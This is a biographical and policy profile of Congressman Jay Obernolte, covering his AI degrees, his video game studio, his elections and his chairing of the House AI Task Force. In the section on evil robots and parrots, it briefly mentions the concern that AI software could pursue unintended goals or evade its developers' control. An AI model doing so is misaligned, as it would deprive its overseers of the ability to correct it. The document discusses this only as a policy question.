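# Jay Obernolte: from video game developer to a leading voice on AI in Congress

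## What did Obernolte study, and what did FarSight Studios make?

Jay Obernolte (born 1970) has been a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from California since January 2021. He represents the 23rd district, which spans parts of San Bernardino, Los Angeles and Kern counties. He chairs the House subcommittee on research and technology, and since April 2026 he has also chaired the House Republican Policy Committee. The second post makes him the fourth-ranking House Republican, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile from a watchdog group. In AI policy he is known for supporting preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. He is also known for supporting sectoral regulation, which leaves AI oversight to the agencies that already regulate each field, such as medicine or aviation,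 instead of creating one AI agency. In July 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill on the most advanced AI models. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a national, risk-based framework. Profiles usually attribute his standing on AI to his degrees and his video game company, but they disagree about both.

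### The degrees

Obernolte learned to program on an Apple II that his father brought home with a book on coding. He was eight according to a May 2023 Washington Post profile republished by the Press Herald, but in seventh grade according to Orange County Coast's *Rep. Jay Obernolte is driving the AI conversation in Congress*, a repost of an Orange County Register profile. The machine had no disk drive or cassette interface, so he had to retype his programs each time he switched it on. At high school in Fresno, he wrote educational software as an independent study project.

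Obernolte went on to earn three degrees. Voteview's *OBERNOLTE, Jay (1970-)* reproduces his entry in the Biographical Directory of the United States Congress, which lists a bachelor of science from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1992, a master of science from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1997, and a doctorate in public administration from California Baptist University in 2020. The directory gives no subject for the first two. The Caltech degree was in engineering and applied science, with a focus on computer science. Obernolte's campaign calls it computer engineering, which describes the work fairly but isn't the degree's name. The UCLA degree was in artificial intelligence. He also worked towards a doctorate in AI at UCLA but never finished it.

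The doctorate Obernolte holds is for a dissertation on budget conflicts between the executive and legislative branches, not for work in computing. The subject was a natural one for a former vice chair of the California State Assembly's budget committee. Some profiles have confused this degree with the AI doctorate he started. For example, *Profile of Republican Representative Obernolte from California District 23* (2025), from The Nation's Leaders from Coast to Coast, credits him with a PhD in artificial intelligence. The congressional directory lists no such degree, and Obernolte has said he chose his company over finishing the AI doctorate.

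### What AI meant at UCLA in the 1990s

Obernolte told the Post that he studied natural language processing and computer vision at UCLA. Both fields still have the same names, but their methods have changed almost completely since then.

Natural language processing tries to get computers to handle ordinary written or spoken language. Around 1990, many language programs relied on rules that people wrote by hand. A typical system looked up each word in a dictionary, used a grammar to identify the subject and object, and turned the result into a logical formula for querying a database. This worked for narrow tasks, such as answering questions about flight timetables, but failed on sentences the programmers had not foreseen.

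Over the decade researchers turned to statistics. A common tool was the trigram model, which estimates the chance of the next word from the two words before it, simply by counting in a large body of text:

P(third word | first two words) = count(all three words in sequence) ÷ count(first two words in sequence)

If "the stock" occurs 100 times in the text and "the stock market" 30 times, the model gives "market" a probability of 0.3 after "the stock". A sequence that never occurs in the text gets a probability of zero, even if it makes sense, so researchers worked hard on formulas that shifted some probability to unseen sequences.

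Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, still learn by predicting the next piece of text. But they use neural networks, which contain billions of numbers adjusted automatically during training, and they can take into account many thousands of preceding words, while a trigram model uses two. Most of them use a network design called the transformer, which dates from 2017, twenty years after Obernolte's master's degree.

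Computer vision, the extraction of information from images, went through a similar change. A typical program of the 1990s followed steps designed by an engineer. It found the points where brightness changed sharply, joined them into edges, and compared the edges with a stored outline of the object. Small neural networks, the forerunners of today's image recognition systems, could already read handwritten digits, but most researchers still chose by hand which features the computer should look for. Networks that learn those features from data became dominant only after 2012.

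Probability, the dependence of a model on its data, and a feel for how programs fail all carry over from that training, but it did not cover the systems Congress now debates. In the 2023 interview, Obernolte compared large language models to parrots, which repeat what they have heard without understanding it. The comparison suits a trigram model but is a poor description of current systems, which solve problems whose answers nobody had written down.

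### The "only member" claim

In *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, Obernolte (2023) called himself "the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI". Others have since repeated the claim, including the Ripon Society in *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025) and CSIS, a Washington think tank, on its podcast page *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation*.

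The claim concerns only the subject of a graduate degree. The Post counted Obernolte among "a handful" of lawmakers with computer science degrees, so he is not the only trained computer scientist in Congress.

The obvious challenger is Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. George Mason University's *Congressman Don Beyer Mason student and lifelong learner* records that he enrolled there in fall 2022, aiming for a master's in computer science with a concentration in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. In WTOP's *Va. Rep. Don Beyer returns to studies* (2023), Beyer said that, according to the university, this was the closest thing it offered to an AI degree. News reports from 2023 that had Beyer "pursuing a master's" were premature, because he first had to make up undergraduate courses in mathematics and programming. He expected to take about seven but needed ten.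 In George Mason University's *The Future OF Fusion Energy And AI With Hon. Don Beyer* (2026), he was finishing the tenth and expected to start his first graduate course in January 2026.

So Obernolte's claim still held at the start of 2026, and Beyer, a part-time student, is unlikely to have completed a master's in the eleven months since. When Beyer does finish, his degree will be in computer science, so Obernolte could still truthfully make the same claim. It would mean less, though, because a master's focused on machine learning from the late 2020s will be more relevant to current systems than a master's in AI from 1997.

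### From drawing programs to pinball

FarSight Studios, at first called FarSight Technologies, began while Obernolte was a student. Its first release was *Videomation* (1991), a colouring and animation program for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES). *Art Alive!*, a similar program for Sega's rival console, came out the same year. The studio then took whatever work publishers would pay for, including *David Crane's Amazing Tennis* and the Sega version of *Action 52*, a cartridge of 52 small games that Sega Retro's *FarSight Technologies* calls "infamous".

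FarSight built its business on football games. In the mid-1990s it developed several National Football League (NFL) games for Sega, including *NFL '95* and *Prime Time NFL Football Starring Deion Sanders*. It then made college football games for Electronic Arts and *ESPN NFL PrimeTime 2002* for the Japanese publisher Konami. In 2002 the NFL restricted the licences for its brand, so Konami had to stop making NFL games and FarSight lost its main line of work.

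The replacement grew out of *Mojo!* (2003), a puzzle game in which the player rolls a ball through obstacle courses. It got mixed reviews, but FarSight could reuse its engine, the underlying software that runs a game, to simulate pinball. The studio chose to copy real machines because it thought existing tables already had the complexity a good game needs, but this required more licences. Tim Arnold, who founded the Pinball Hall of Fame museum, advised that designs by the manufacturer Gottlieb would be the cheapest and easiest to get, and a Gottlieb collection came out in 2004. It did well enough for FarSight to pay for the more expensive Williams designs. The Williams collection came out in 2008 to good reviews but disappointing sales. FarSight supplemented its pinball games with contract work, including *Game Party* for the Nintendo Wii, which took six months to develop, children's baseball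 and football games for Atari, and a tie-in to the film *Hotel for Dogs*.

*The Pinball Arcade*, released in February 2012, was the first game FarSight published itself. Designers took physical machines apart and photographed the pieces. The software emulated each machine's electronics and ran its original program, so the rules and scoring matched the real table. The licence for one table, based on the television series *The Twilight Zone*, cost $55,000. FarSight raised the money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where more than 2,300 people gave $75,000, and the surplus went towards further licences. By 2013 players had downloaded the game more than seven million times. Downloads are a poor guide to income, though, because FarSight gave away a sample and charged by the table. With the later *Stern Pinball Arcade* (2016), players got one table free and paid $5 to $10 for others.

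FarSight had built its catalogue through licences, but in May 2018 it announced that it would stop producing games under licence from Williams and Bally, and *The Pinball Arcade* lost 61 tables. It was the second time in sixteen years that the company had lost a large part of its business because of a rights holder's terms. FarSight has since turned to sports with smaller leagues and, presumably, cheaper rights: professional bowling from 2019, cornhole in 2023 and pickleball in 2024.

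FarSight was a small firm throughout, with just over 30 employees in 2013. Obernolte's campaign credits him with creating "hundreds of jobs", which is plausible only as a total over three decades.

### What Obernolte did himself

Obernolte's game credits roughly show how his job changed. MobyGames, a database of game credits, attributes 24 games to him. He has programming credits on *Prime Time NFL* and *NFL 98*, and was lead programmer on *NCAA Football 98* (1997). He was technical director, responsible for a game's underlying technology, on *NASCAR Road Racing* (1999), *ESPN NFL PrimeTime 2002* and one version of the Gottlieb pinball collection (2005). From 2006 until his last credit in 2012, he is listed only as president. By then his work included negotiation, and *Game Developer* magazine put him and Bobby King, FarSight's vice president of product development, on its 2012 "Power 50"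 list for their licensing of pinball tables.

In the 2023 article, Obernolte described himself as a programmer who had written "millions of lines of code over a 30-year career". His credits can't confirm the number of lines, but they show that he programmed mostly in the 1990s and directed technical work until about 2005. The thirty years are therefore better read as his time in the software business.

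### Three disputed points

Accounts of the company's beginnings differ on when it started, whom Obernolte worked for and which game ended his doctorate.

Sega Retro and the Revolving Door Project date FarSight's founding to 1988, while Obernolte's campaign says he started it in a college dorm room in 1990. The 1988 date is barely possible, because he finished high school that year and would have had to start the company in his first months at Caltech. Sega Retro's only reference is the studio's contact page from October 2001, which is more likely to be a source for the studio's address than for its founding date. The 1990 date fits better with a first release in 1991, and it comes from the founder's own campaign. Paid programming under the FarSight name may have begun in 1988.

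Accounts also differ on who hired Obernolte. In some, Nintendo itself hired him while he was at Caltech, but the Post reports that he got work with "a company that worked with Nintendo". THQ and Virgin Games, independent publishers that sold software for Nintendo's console, released FarSight's two NES titles, *Videomation* and *Color a Dinosaur*, which supports the Post's version. The Post seems to have the timing slightly wrong, though, since it puts this job after graduation in 1992 and *Videomation* was on sale in 1991.

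The Post says *NFL '95* was the hit that ended Obernolte's doctorate, while the Orange County Register profile says it was *David Crane's Amazing Tennis*, which it calls his "first video game". Football seems more likely from the dates. The tennis game came out in 1993, a year after he left Caltech, when he could hardly have got far into a doctorate. *NFL '95* came out in 1994, and more Sega football followed before he took the master's in 1997. Sega Retro's list of FarSight's Sega games includes the tennis game and omits *NFL '95*, but it also omits *Art Alive!*, and the site marks the article as needing work. "First video game" is defensible if drawing programs do not count as games. It is also possible that the tennis game was his first success and that football later forced him to give up the doctorate.

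Obernolte told the Post that "either I could finish my doctorate or I could start a company". Taken literally, this contradicts every reported founding date for FarSight, which had been selling software since 1991. He must have meant turning a sideline into a full-time business. WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024) likewise describes a "side hustle" that took off.

### Who runs FarSight now

Obernolte still owns the studio. *Jay Obernolte*, a biography on the website of the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes him in the present tense as a "video game developer and business owner". As of 2024, he still headed the company but no longer oversaw its daily operations. The Revolving Door Project says he stepped back in 2013 because of his work in the State Assembly. The year and the reason do not quite match, because he announced his candidacy for the Assembly only in February 2014 and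 took his seat that December. In 2013 he was mayor of Big Bear Lake, the town where FarSight has its offices.

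## How did a studio owner in Big Bear Lake reach Congress?

Obernolte began his political career on the board of a small mountain airport, then served on the city council and in the State Assembly before reaching the US House. He entered both the Assembly and the House by winning a safe seat that another Republican had given up. Tim Donnelly left the Assembly in 2014 to run for governor, and Paul Cook announced in 2019 that he would retire from Congress. Obernolte won his first six general elections comfortably but nearly lost the seventh, in November 2026.

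| Year | Seat | Democratic opponent | Obernolte's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | State Assembly, 33rd district | John Coffey | 65.9% |
| 2016 | State Assembly, 33rd district | Scott Markovich | about 60% |
| 2018 | State Assembly, 33rd district | Socorro Cisneros | 60.2% |
| 2020 | US House, 8th district | Chris Bubser | 56.1% |
| 2022 | US House, 23rd district | Derek Marshall | 61.0% |
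| 2024 | US House, 23rd district | Derek Marshall | 60.1% |
| 2026 | US House, 23rd district (new boundaries) | Tessa Lynn Hodge | narrow win |

### From the airport to the city council

Obernolte got into politics through flying. He was a tenant at the airport in Big Bear City, according to the Press Herald, and in 2005 he won a seat on the board of the district that runs it. A California airport district is a local government that only handles airport business. Its directors set the budget and hangar fees and choose which repairs to pay for. Obernolte served for five years, including three as the board's president.

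In 2010 Obernolte won a seat on the city council of Big Bear Lake, a resort town of about 5,000 people. The Press Herald puts him on the "Big Bear City Council", which doesn't exist. Big Bear City is a separate community with no city government, and San Bernardino County governs it. The Big Bear Lake council passes the town's budget, controls building and hires the city manager. It also chooses the mayor from among its members, so Obernolte became mayor through a vote of his fellow councillors rather than a citywide election. He also sat on regional boards for fire protection, waste and public transport.

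Rick Herrick, who served with Obernolte on the council, described him to the Orange County Register as "definitely conservative" but pragmatic about getting things done. Obernolte and his wife held regular dinners for colleagues in Big Bear Lake, and later for legislators of both parties in Sacramento and Washington. He gives a business reason for going into politics. In the Orange County Coast profile, he doubted that his children could build a company in California as he had built FarSight, however hard they worked.

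### The 2014 primary

Obernolte announced his run for the Assembly, the lower house of California's legislature, in February 2014. California had recently replaced separate party primaries with a top-two system, which voters approved in 2010. All the candidates for a seat appear on one primary ballot, and every voter can choose any of them. The two with the most votes go on to the general election, even if they belong to the same party.

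Nine Republicans and one Democrat, John Coffey, ran in the 33rd district. Coffey came first with 23.1%. Obernolte came second with 18.8%, or 8,028 votes, 462 more than Michelle Ambrozic, another Republican. Two other Republicans took about 15% and 14%.

The nine Republicans together won almost 77% of the vote, so whichever of them finished second was nearly certain to beat Coffey in November. Obernolte's 462-vote lead over Ambrozic therefore effectively decided who would enter the Assembly. He went on to beat Coffey by more than 22,000 votes.

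The new rules probably made little difference to this result. If everyone had voted the same way in separate party primaries, Obernolte would still have been the Republican nominee and Coffey his opponent. The rules would have mattered if Coffey had stayed out, because Obernolte would then probably have faced Ambrozic or another Republican in November, leaving the district's Democrats to choose between two Republicans.

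### Six years in the minority

Obernolte represented the 33rd Assembly district from December 2014 to November 2020. The district ran from the eastern edge of the Los Angeles area across the Mojave Desert to Nevada and Arizona. Democrats held a large majority in the Assembly throughout his time there, so a Republican could pass a bill only with their support.

His most important post was vice chair of the Budget Committee, which reviews the governor's spending plan each year and prepares the Assembly's version. The post gave him a platform and a detailed knowledge of state finances, but little power to block anything, because since 2010 California has needed only a simple majority to pass a budget. He called one of Democratic governor Jerry Brown's proposals, for $179.45 billion, "responsible", but complained that it did nothing about the state's pension debts or the cost of health care for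 retired employees. He wanted the state to repair existing programmes before starting new ones, and to avoid long-term spending commitments.

The fate of his bills was mixed at best:

- Assembly Bill 2341 (2016) would have moved judgeships from Santa Clara and Alameda counties to counties with backlogged courts, including San Bernardino. It got through the Assembly but died in the Senate Appropriations Committee without a hearing.
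- Assembly Bill 1103 (2017), which he wrote with the San Francisco Democrat Phil Ting, would have let cyclists roll through stop signs when it was safe. It died in committee.
- Assembly Bill 1642 dealt with a fire prevention fee that the state charged many rural property owners. It would have given them 60 days instead of 30 to pay or contest a bill. The issue lost its urgency in July 2017, when the legislature suspended the fee as part of a larger climate law.

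Orange County Coast nevertheless describes him as one of the most productive Republicans in Sacramento and attributes this partly to his willingness to work with Democrats.

### Was he the Assembly's "go-to guy" on technology?

Don Wagner, a Republican who served with Obernolte in the Assembly, made the claim to the Register in 2024. Brian Jones, then the Republican leader in the State Senate, told the paper that Obernolte was "really gifted" at explaining technology to colleagues who did not understand it. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Los Angeles Democrat now also in Congress, said she and Obernolte had worked together on technology policy since their time in the legislature.

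Obernolte's assignments are consistent with this. In January 2016 he joined the legislature's Technology and Innovation Caucus, an informal group co-chaired by two Democrats, Ian Calderon and Evan Low. He was vice chair of a committee that covered internet media along with arts, sports and tourism, and he sat on the Utilities and Commerce Committee, which deals with telecommunications. When Frontier Communications took over Verizon's phone and internet network in 2016, Obernolte complained that his constituents' landline service had got worse.

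The evidence that he led on technology as a lawmaker is weaker. Orange County Coast calls him an early leader on data privacy legislation but names no bill. The most important privacy law passed during his time in the Assembly was the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which lets Californians find out what data a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop the company from selling it. Ed Chau, a Democrat, was the bill's lead author, and no legislator voted against it, so a vote for it doesn't show leadership.

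The same is true of the Assembly's best-known step on AI in those years, a 2018 resolution endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles. These 23 guidelines for safe and beneficial AI came out of a 2017 conference of researchers in California. Kevin Kiley, another Republican, introduced the nonbinding resolution, and the legislature adopted it unanimously.

Wagner's testimony is also limited because he left the Assembly in 2016, so he saw only Obernolte's first two years there and none of the debate on the privacy act. Kamlager-Dove arrived in 2018 and belongs to the other party, which makes her the better witness for the later years. All three colleagues spoke after Obernolte had become prominent on AI in Congress, which may have coloured their memories. Their accounts are good evidence that members went to him for technical explanations, but weaker evidence that he shaped the state's technology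 laws, which would have been difficult for a member of a small minority in any case.

### The 2020 election and the votes of January 2021

Cook's retirement opened the seat in California's 8th congressional district, which covered Mono and Inyo counties and most of the land area of San Bernardino County. Much of the district overlapped with Obernolte's Assembly district. He announced his candidacy in September 2019.

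One of his rivals was Donnelly, whom he had succeeded in the Assembly in 2014. President Donald Trump endorsed Obernolte in February 2020, shortly before the March primary, when it could most help him stand out from other Republicans. Obernolte came first with 35.0%, Democrat Chris Bubser second with 28.7% and Donnelly third with 20.7%. It is impossible to tell how much of his lead over Donnelly he owed to Trump, but a Republican with 35% in the primary was in a strong position to win a district like this one. In November Obernolte beat Bubser by 56.1% to 43.9%.

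Obernolte took his seat on January 3, 2021. Three days later, when Congress met to count the electoral votes that made Joe Biden president, he and most other House Republicans voted to reject those of Arizona and Pennsylvania. Both objections failed. Obernolte argued that judges or executive officials in those states had changed election rules without the legislature's approval. The argument has some basis in the Constitution, which lets each legislature decide how its state appoints electors. But as the Press Herald points out, Trump's legal challenges in both states had already failed. Upholding the objections would also have cancelled the votes of millions of people who had followed the rules they were given.

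A mob of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol the same day. Obernolte called for the prosecution of those responsible. A week later, he voted against impeaching Trump for inciting them, saying that impeachment "will only divide our nation further". In 2023 he declined to comment on these votes.

They are a poor guide to the rest of his record. By 2023, Voteview's analysis of roll-call votes placed him to the left of 87% of House Republicans. In 2022, he was one of 47 House Republicans who voted for the Respect for Marriage Act, which protects same-sex marriage in federal law.

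### A narrow escape in 2026

New boundaries turned Obernolte's seat into the 23rd district in 2022, and he won about 60% of the vote there twice. In November 2025, California voters changed the boundaries again by approving Proposition 50, which replaced the state's congressional map with one designed to give Democrats about five more seats. It was a response to a similar move by Republicans in Texas.

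A map like this works partly by concentrating the other party's voters in a few districts, which makes those districts safer for that party and the rest harder for it to win. Obernolte's district was one of the safer ones. The Cook Partisan Voting Index, which compares a district's presidential vote with the national result, rated the new 23rd district R+9, meaning the Republican share there was about nine percentage points higher than in the country as a whole. In an evenly divided year, a typical Republican could expect around 59%, close to what Obernolte had been getting.

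The new district also took in part of Riverside County, where voters seem to have been friendly to him. The California Secretary of State's *U.S. House of Representatives District 23* shows him with 64.6% there and 57.1% across the whole district in an incomplete count of the June 2026 primary. Tessa Lynn Hodge, the leading Democrat, had 21.2% districtwide, and the three Democrats together had less than 38%.

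November was very different. On November 5, two days after the election, the local radio station KBHR's *Unofficial Election Results Update* (2026) showed Obernolte ahead of Hodge by only 70,997 votes to 68,057, or 51.1% to 48.9%. These figures appear to cover San Bernardino County alone. KBHR put turnout at 34.0%, but the county's final turnout was just over 50%, according to Inland News Today's *San Bernardino County certifies election results* (2026), so about a third of the county's ballots were still uncounted. The final margin across the district could therefore have been noticeably wider or narrower.

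The Associated Press called the race for Obernolte on November 16, thirteen days after the election. It was the last House race in California to be called. Miller (2026) described it as "unexpectedly close" in *5 races that changed the face of California’s congressional delegation*, an article for the news site CalMatters.

Miller attributes the Republicans' heavy losses in California largely to Proposition 50. Its map explains which Republicans survived, since the party won the four of the state's 52 districts that leaned Republican on the Cook index and no others. But the map doesn't explain why Obernolte came so close to losing one of those four. The national swing to the Democrats explains that better. In the 22nd district, which the index rated almost even, Republican David Valadao lost by more than 35 points. His result was at least sixteen points below what the index would suggest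 in an even year, while Obernolte's early count was about eight points below. The two districts differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that voters had turned against Obernolte in particular.

California elected nine Republicans to the House in 2024. It will have four when the new Congress meets in January 2027, its fewest since the 1930s. They are Obernolte, Tom McClintock, Ken Calvert and Vince Fong. Kiley, who introduced the Asilomar resolution before entering Congress as a Republican, ran as an independent in 2026 and lost.

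## How did Obernolte become House Republicans' leading voice on AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Republicans took control of the House five weeks later. Members of Congress wanted people who could explain AI, and the new majority had few of them. Obernolte was starting his second term with a master's degree in AI and a new seat on one of the most powerful committees in the House. Over the next two years, he became the Republican his colleagues consulted on AI and led the House's main study of AI policy. The main AI bills he backed did not become law.

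### Committee posts

A House bill normally goes first to the committee responsible for its subject, and most bills never leave committee. A member's committee seats therefore largely determine which AI bills he can shape.

| Period | Post | Power over AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Ranking member, Science subcommittee on investigations and oversight | Could question witnesses, but Democrats chose the topics |
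| 2023–2024 | Chairman of the same subcommittee | Could hold hearings and investigate federal AI research and standards |
| 2023–2024 | Member, Energy and Commerce Committee | A vote on bills about data privacy, consumer protection, telecommunications and health |
| By July 2023 | Vice-chair, Congressional AI Caucus | None formally |
| February to December 2024 | Chair, House AI Task Force | Ran the meetings and led the report, but could not send bills to the House floor |

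In June 2021 the House Science Committee listed Obernolte as ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, on its investigations subcommittee. It listed him as chairman in December 2023 and July 2024. The subcommittee can investigate anything within the full committee's jurisdiction, including the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic AI research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops AI standards.

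The Energy and Commerce Committee mattered more for regulation. The press release page of Obernolte's office, *Media*, dates his appointment to January 11, 2023, while the Congressional Record (2023) dates his election by the House to January 25. The dates differ because each party picks its committee members before the House votes on them. In his first term, Obernolte had also sat on the Budget and Natural Resources committees, which have little to do with AI.

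The AI Caucus is an informal group that invites experts to brief members. Its leaders introduced bills together, but the caucus had no power to advance them. Don Beyer, its other vice-chair, recalled in Federal News Network's *New Congressional task force looks to make sure it’s not left behind* that it met once a month but "no legislation was really moving".

### How expertise became influence

In the May 2023 Press Herald profile, Gregory Allen, an AI policy researcher at CSIS, said that Congress often legislates on subjects most members do not understand, so they rely on a colleague whose expertise they trust. Senators used to ask Bill Nelson, a former astronaut, about space. Allen thought Obernolte was trying to earn the same kind of trust on AI, but would not say whether he had succeeded.

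When Republicans took control of the House and needed their own AI expert, Obernolte had little competition in his party. The trade publication MeriTalk counted only four members of Congress with computer science degrees in early 2024, and the best-known technologists besides Obernolte were Democrats. Ted Lieu of California had studied computer science at Stanford. Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist, had programmed neural networks at a particle accelerator in the 1990s. Foster had also chaired the investigations subcommittee in 2021, with Obernolte as his ranking member.

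Obernolte could also explain technology. In March 2023, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee questioned TikTok's chief executive, several members drew ridicule for not understanding basic technology. Obernolte asked how the company's plan to keep American users' data from the Chinese government would work, and said he doubted that it would. By that November, the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, had written an article on AI with him, which appears in his office's *In the News*.

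Obernolte had meanwhile asked Speaker Kevin McCarthy to set up a working group on AI, according to Orange County Coast. Beyer told Federal News Network that McCarthy had talked about a task force but it "never happened". However, a note on Beyer in the Falls Church News-Press (2024) lists him as a former member of McCarthy's bipartisan working group on AI. Most likely, some members met informally but McCarthy never created an official body. The House removed McCarthy as speaker in October 2023, and the turmoil that followed left the House behind the Senate, where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was already holding private forums with AI executives and researchers.

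McCarthy's successor, Mike Johnson, revived the idea. On February 20, 2024, he and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the House AI Task Force and each appointed twelve members. The announcement from the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) named Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair. Office of Ted Lieu's *Leadership on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that in 2023 Lieu introduced the first federal legislation written by AI, a resolution urging Congress to focus on regulating AI.

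### How the Task Force worked

No House committee deals only with information technology. Foster told TIME that he had once counted seven committees claiming part of it, which meant nobody worked on it full time. Johnson and Jeffries therefore chose members from all the main committees involved, including Republicans Darrell Issa and Kat Cammack and Democrats Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Anna Eshoo. The parties had equal numbers, which was unusual because the majority normally takes more seats on a House committee.

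The group first met privately in Johnson's office. In Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*, Obernolte said he wanted members to feel free to ask questions that might "expose a little bit of hesitancy or ignorance". Early on, the group met at nine on the mornings when members flew home, and members took turns naming their priorities, which Beyer said came down to twelve topics. The speakers included the heads of large AI companies, IBM's research director Dario Gil and the investor Marc Andreessen. Photographers, illustrators, songwriters and publishers also described how AI trained on their work might affect their income.

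The group held 25 hearings and roundtables in ten months, and Obernolte had a good deal of control over whom the members heard. Beyer said that enough people had asked him for a slot to fill three or four years, so he would have to be selective. The sessions were closed, so it was hard for outsiders to judge which arguments had persuaded the group. Colleagues from both parties nevertheless thought Obernolte ran it fairly. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025), Issa said Obernolte did not push his own conclusions, and Ocasio-Cortez praised him for dropping the usual practice of running meetings by seniority and party. He also invited the members to dinner at his home on Capitol Hill.

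### Evil robots and parrots

In these years, Obernolte often said he worried more about AI's risks to privacy, its use in disinformation and crime, and its concentration in a few companies than about "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes" taking over the world.

Obernolte's most developed argument was about privacy. Companies often remove names from personal data before selling or sharing it, but someone who combines several data sets can often work out whom a record describes. For example, a health record without a name might still contain a birth date, sex and postcode, which could link it to a voter list that has the same details next to a name. AI makes this matching faster and can use the combined record to predict how a person will behave. Obernolte feared that companies or governments would use such predictions to influence people. In *Top lawmaker on AI working group*, he told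 Shaw (2024) that privacy should be a short-term priority and complained that Congress had left it to the states.

On crime, Obernolte argued in The Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that a tool that makes people more productive will do the same for those who "do not mean well". He also worried that big companies would hoard training data and do the most advanced research privately, out of universities' reach.

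He still opposed a pause in AI development, which some researchers and industry figures called for in 2023, because he expected AI's benefits to far outweigh its drawbacks. He argued that every major expansion of the US economy had followed a rise in worker productivity, and that AI could reverse what he said was a six-year decline in productivity. He was wrong about the decline. Output per hour fell in 2022, but in 2023 it was still well above its 2017 level.

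Obernolte has compared language models to parrots. "There is no there, there," he said of ChatGPT in 2023, meaning that it had no deeper understanding of what it wrote. The comparison is now out of date, because current models solve problems that nobody had solved before. He also said that ChatGPT was not self-aware, and a model's ability to solve hard problems does not settle that question.

The robot line was a poor answer even in 2023. Researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, worry about software that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and such software would not need a robot body or laser eyes. Two Task Force members, Beyer and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, took this seriously from the start. They said in TIME's *How a New Bipartisan Task Force Is Thinking About Artificial Intelligence* that the group should consider whether AI could threaten humanity's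 existence. Beyer argued that even a one in a thousand chance was too high to ignore. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, replied that good rules for smaller risks would also protect against catastrophe, and that focusing on catastrophe distracted from harm AI was already doing.

Jacobs's argument works where the same safeguard covers both kinds of risk, as security testing might. It works less well for a model that evades its developers' control, because rules on hiring software or medical devices do not address that risk. Obernolte's position has also changed. In July 2026 he introduced a bill specifically about the most advanced models.

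### The disagreement with Lieu

Obernolte and Lieu both wanted Congress to regulate AI but disagreed about who should write the rules. In February 2023 Lieu told the Washington Post that one general agency would work better than Congress regulating "artificial intelligence in every discrete instance in which it is used". An agency can employ specialists and change its rules without waiting for a new law, which is useful when the technology changes every few months.

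Obernolte replied that handing the whole issue to a bureaucracy would be wrong. He wanted Congress to set the rules and keep updating them, with agencies filling in the details. He also favoured sectoral regulation, because the danger of an AI system depends on how it is used and existing agencies know their fields. His favourite example was the Food and Drug Administration, which by late 2024 had handled more than a thousand applications involving AI in medical devices. He told WTOP that few uses of AI could be riskier than in a device that helps doctors make decisions or sits inside a patient's body, and that the agency was already handling such devices.

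The example works well for products with a clear purpose, but less well for a general model, which may write essays for one user and search for security flaws for another. No sectoral agency is clearly responsible for such a model before its release.

Obernolte's plan also depended on Congress legislating often. He told the Ripon Society that Congress should pass "10 bills this year, and 10 bills next year", each dealing with part of the problem. Congress passed far fewer in 2024, which strengthens Lieu's case for an agency. But Lieu's plan also needed Congress to pass at least one bill, to create the agency.

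Obernolte often used the European Union as a warning. He said it had got "way out over its skis" with its AI Act, and that heavy rules would hurt small firms, which can't afford the lawyers that Apple and Google have. His point about small firms is reasonable, but he exaggerated the contrast with the United States. He told Fox News that Europe had imposed a broad licensing scheme. The AI Act bans a few uses and sets requirements for those it classes as high-risk, but many developers of high-risk systems can check their own compliance. It also leaves much of the checking of medical devices to the bodies that already do it. He suggested that the act was meant to solve the problem once and for all, but it lets the European Commission revise the list of high-risk uses.

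### What the Task Force recommended

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence (2024) published its report on December 17. According to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), it is 253 pages long and has 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. The chapters cover topics including national security, copyright, farming and energy.

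Obernolte's view on the structure of regulation prevailed. The members endorsed sectoral regulation as a guiding principle and did not propose a general AI agency. They wanted Congress to give existing regulators the expertise and tools to deal with AI in their own fields. They also adopted his incremental approach because they believed nobody could write a lasting law for a technology that was changing so quickly. Lieu, who signed the report as co-chair, had said in 2023 that he was not sure he and Obernolte disagreed about the result they wanted.

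The Task Force was much more cautious about preemption. It treated the subject as legally complicated and explained that a federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Congress can also override state law on one question and leave others alone. The members did not say which approach they preferred, but recommended a study of the federal and state rules that already applied to AI in different sectors. The report therefore offers little support for a broad override of state AI laws, though it doesn't rule one out.

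Most of the other recommendations were similarly modest:

- People should take part in highly consequential decisions that use AI, so that they can spot and correct its mistakes.
- Privacy laws should apply to all technologies instead of singling out AI.
- Congress should address the harm from deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, and clarify how intellectual property law applies to AI.
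- The government should keep watching the risks of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The members found little evidence so far for restricting them.

None of the 15 chapters is about the loss of human control over AI, despite Beyer's and Franklin's request. The members' closest recommendation was to evaluate whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

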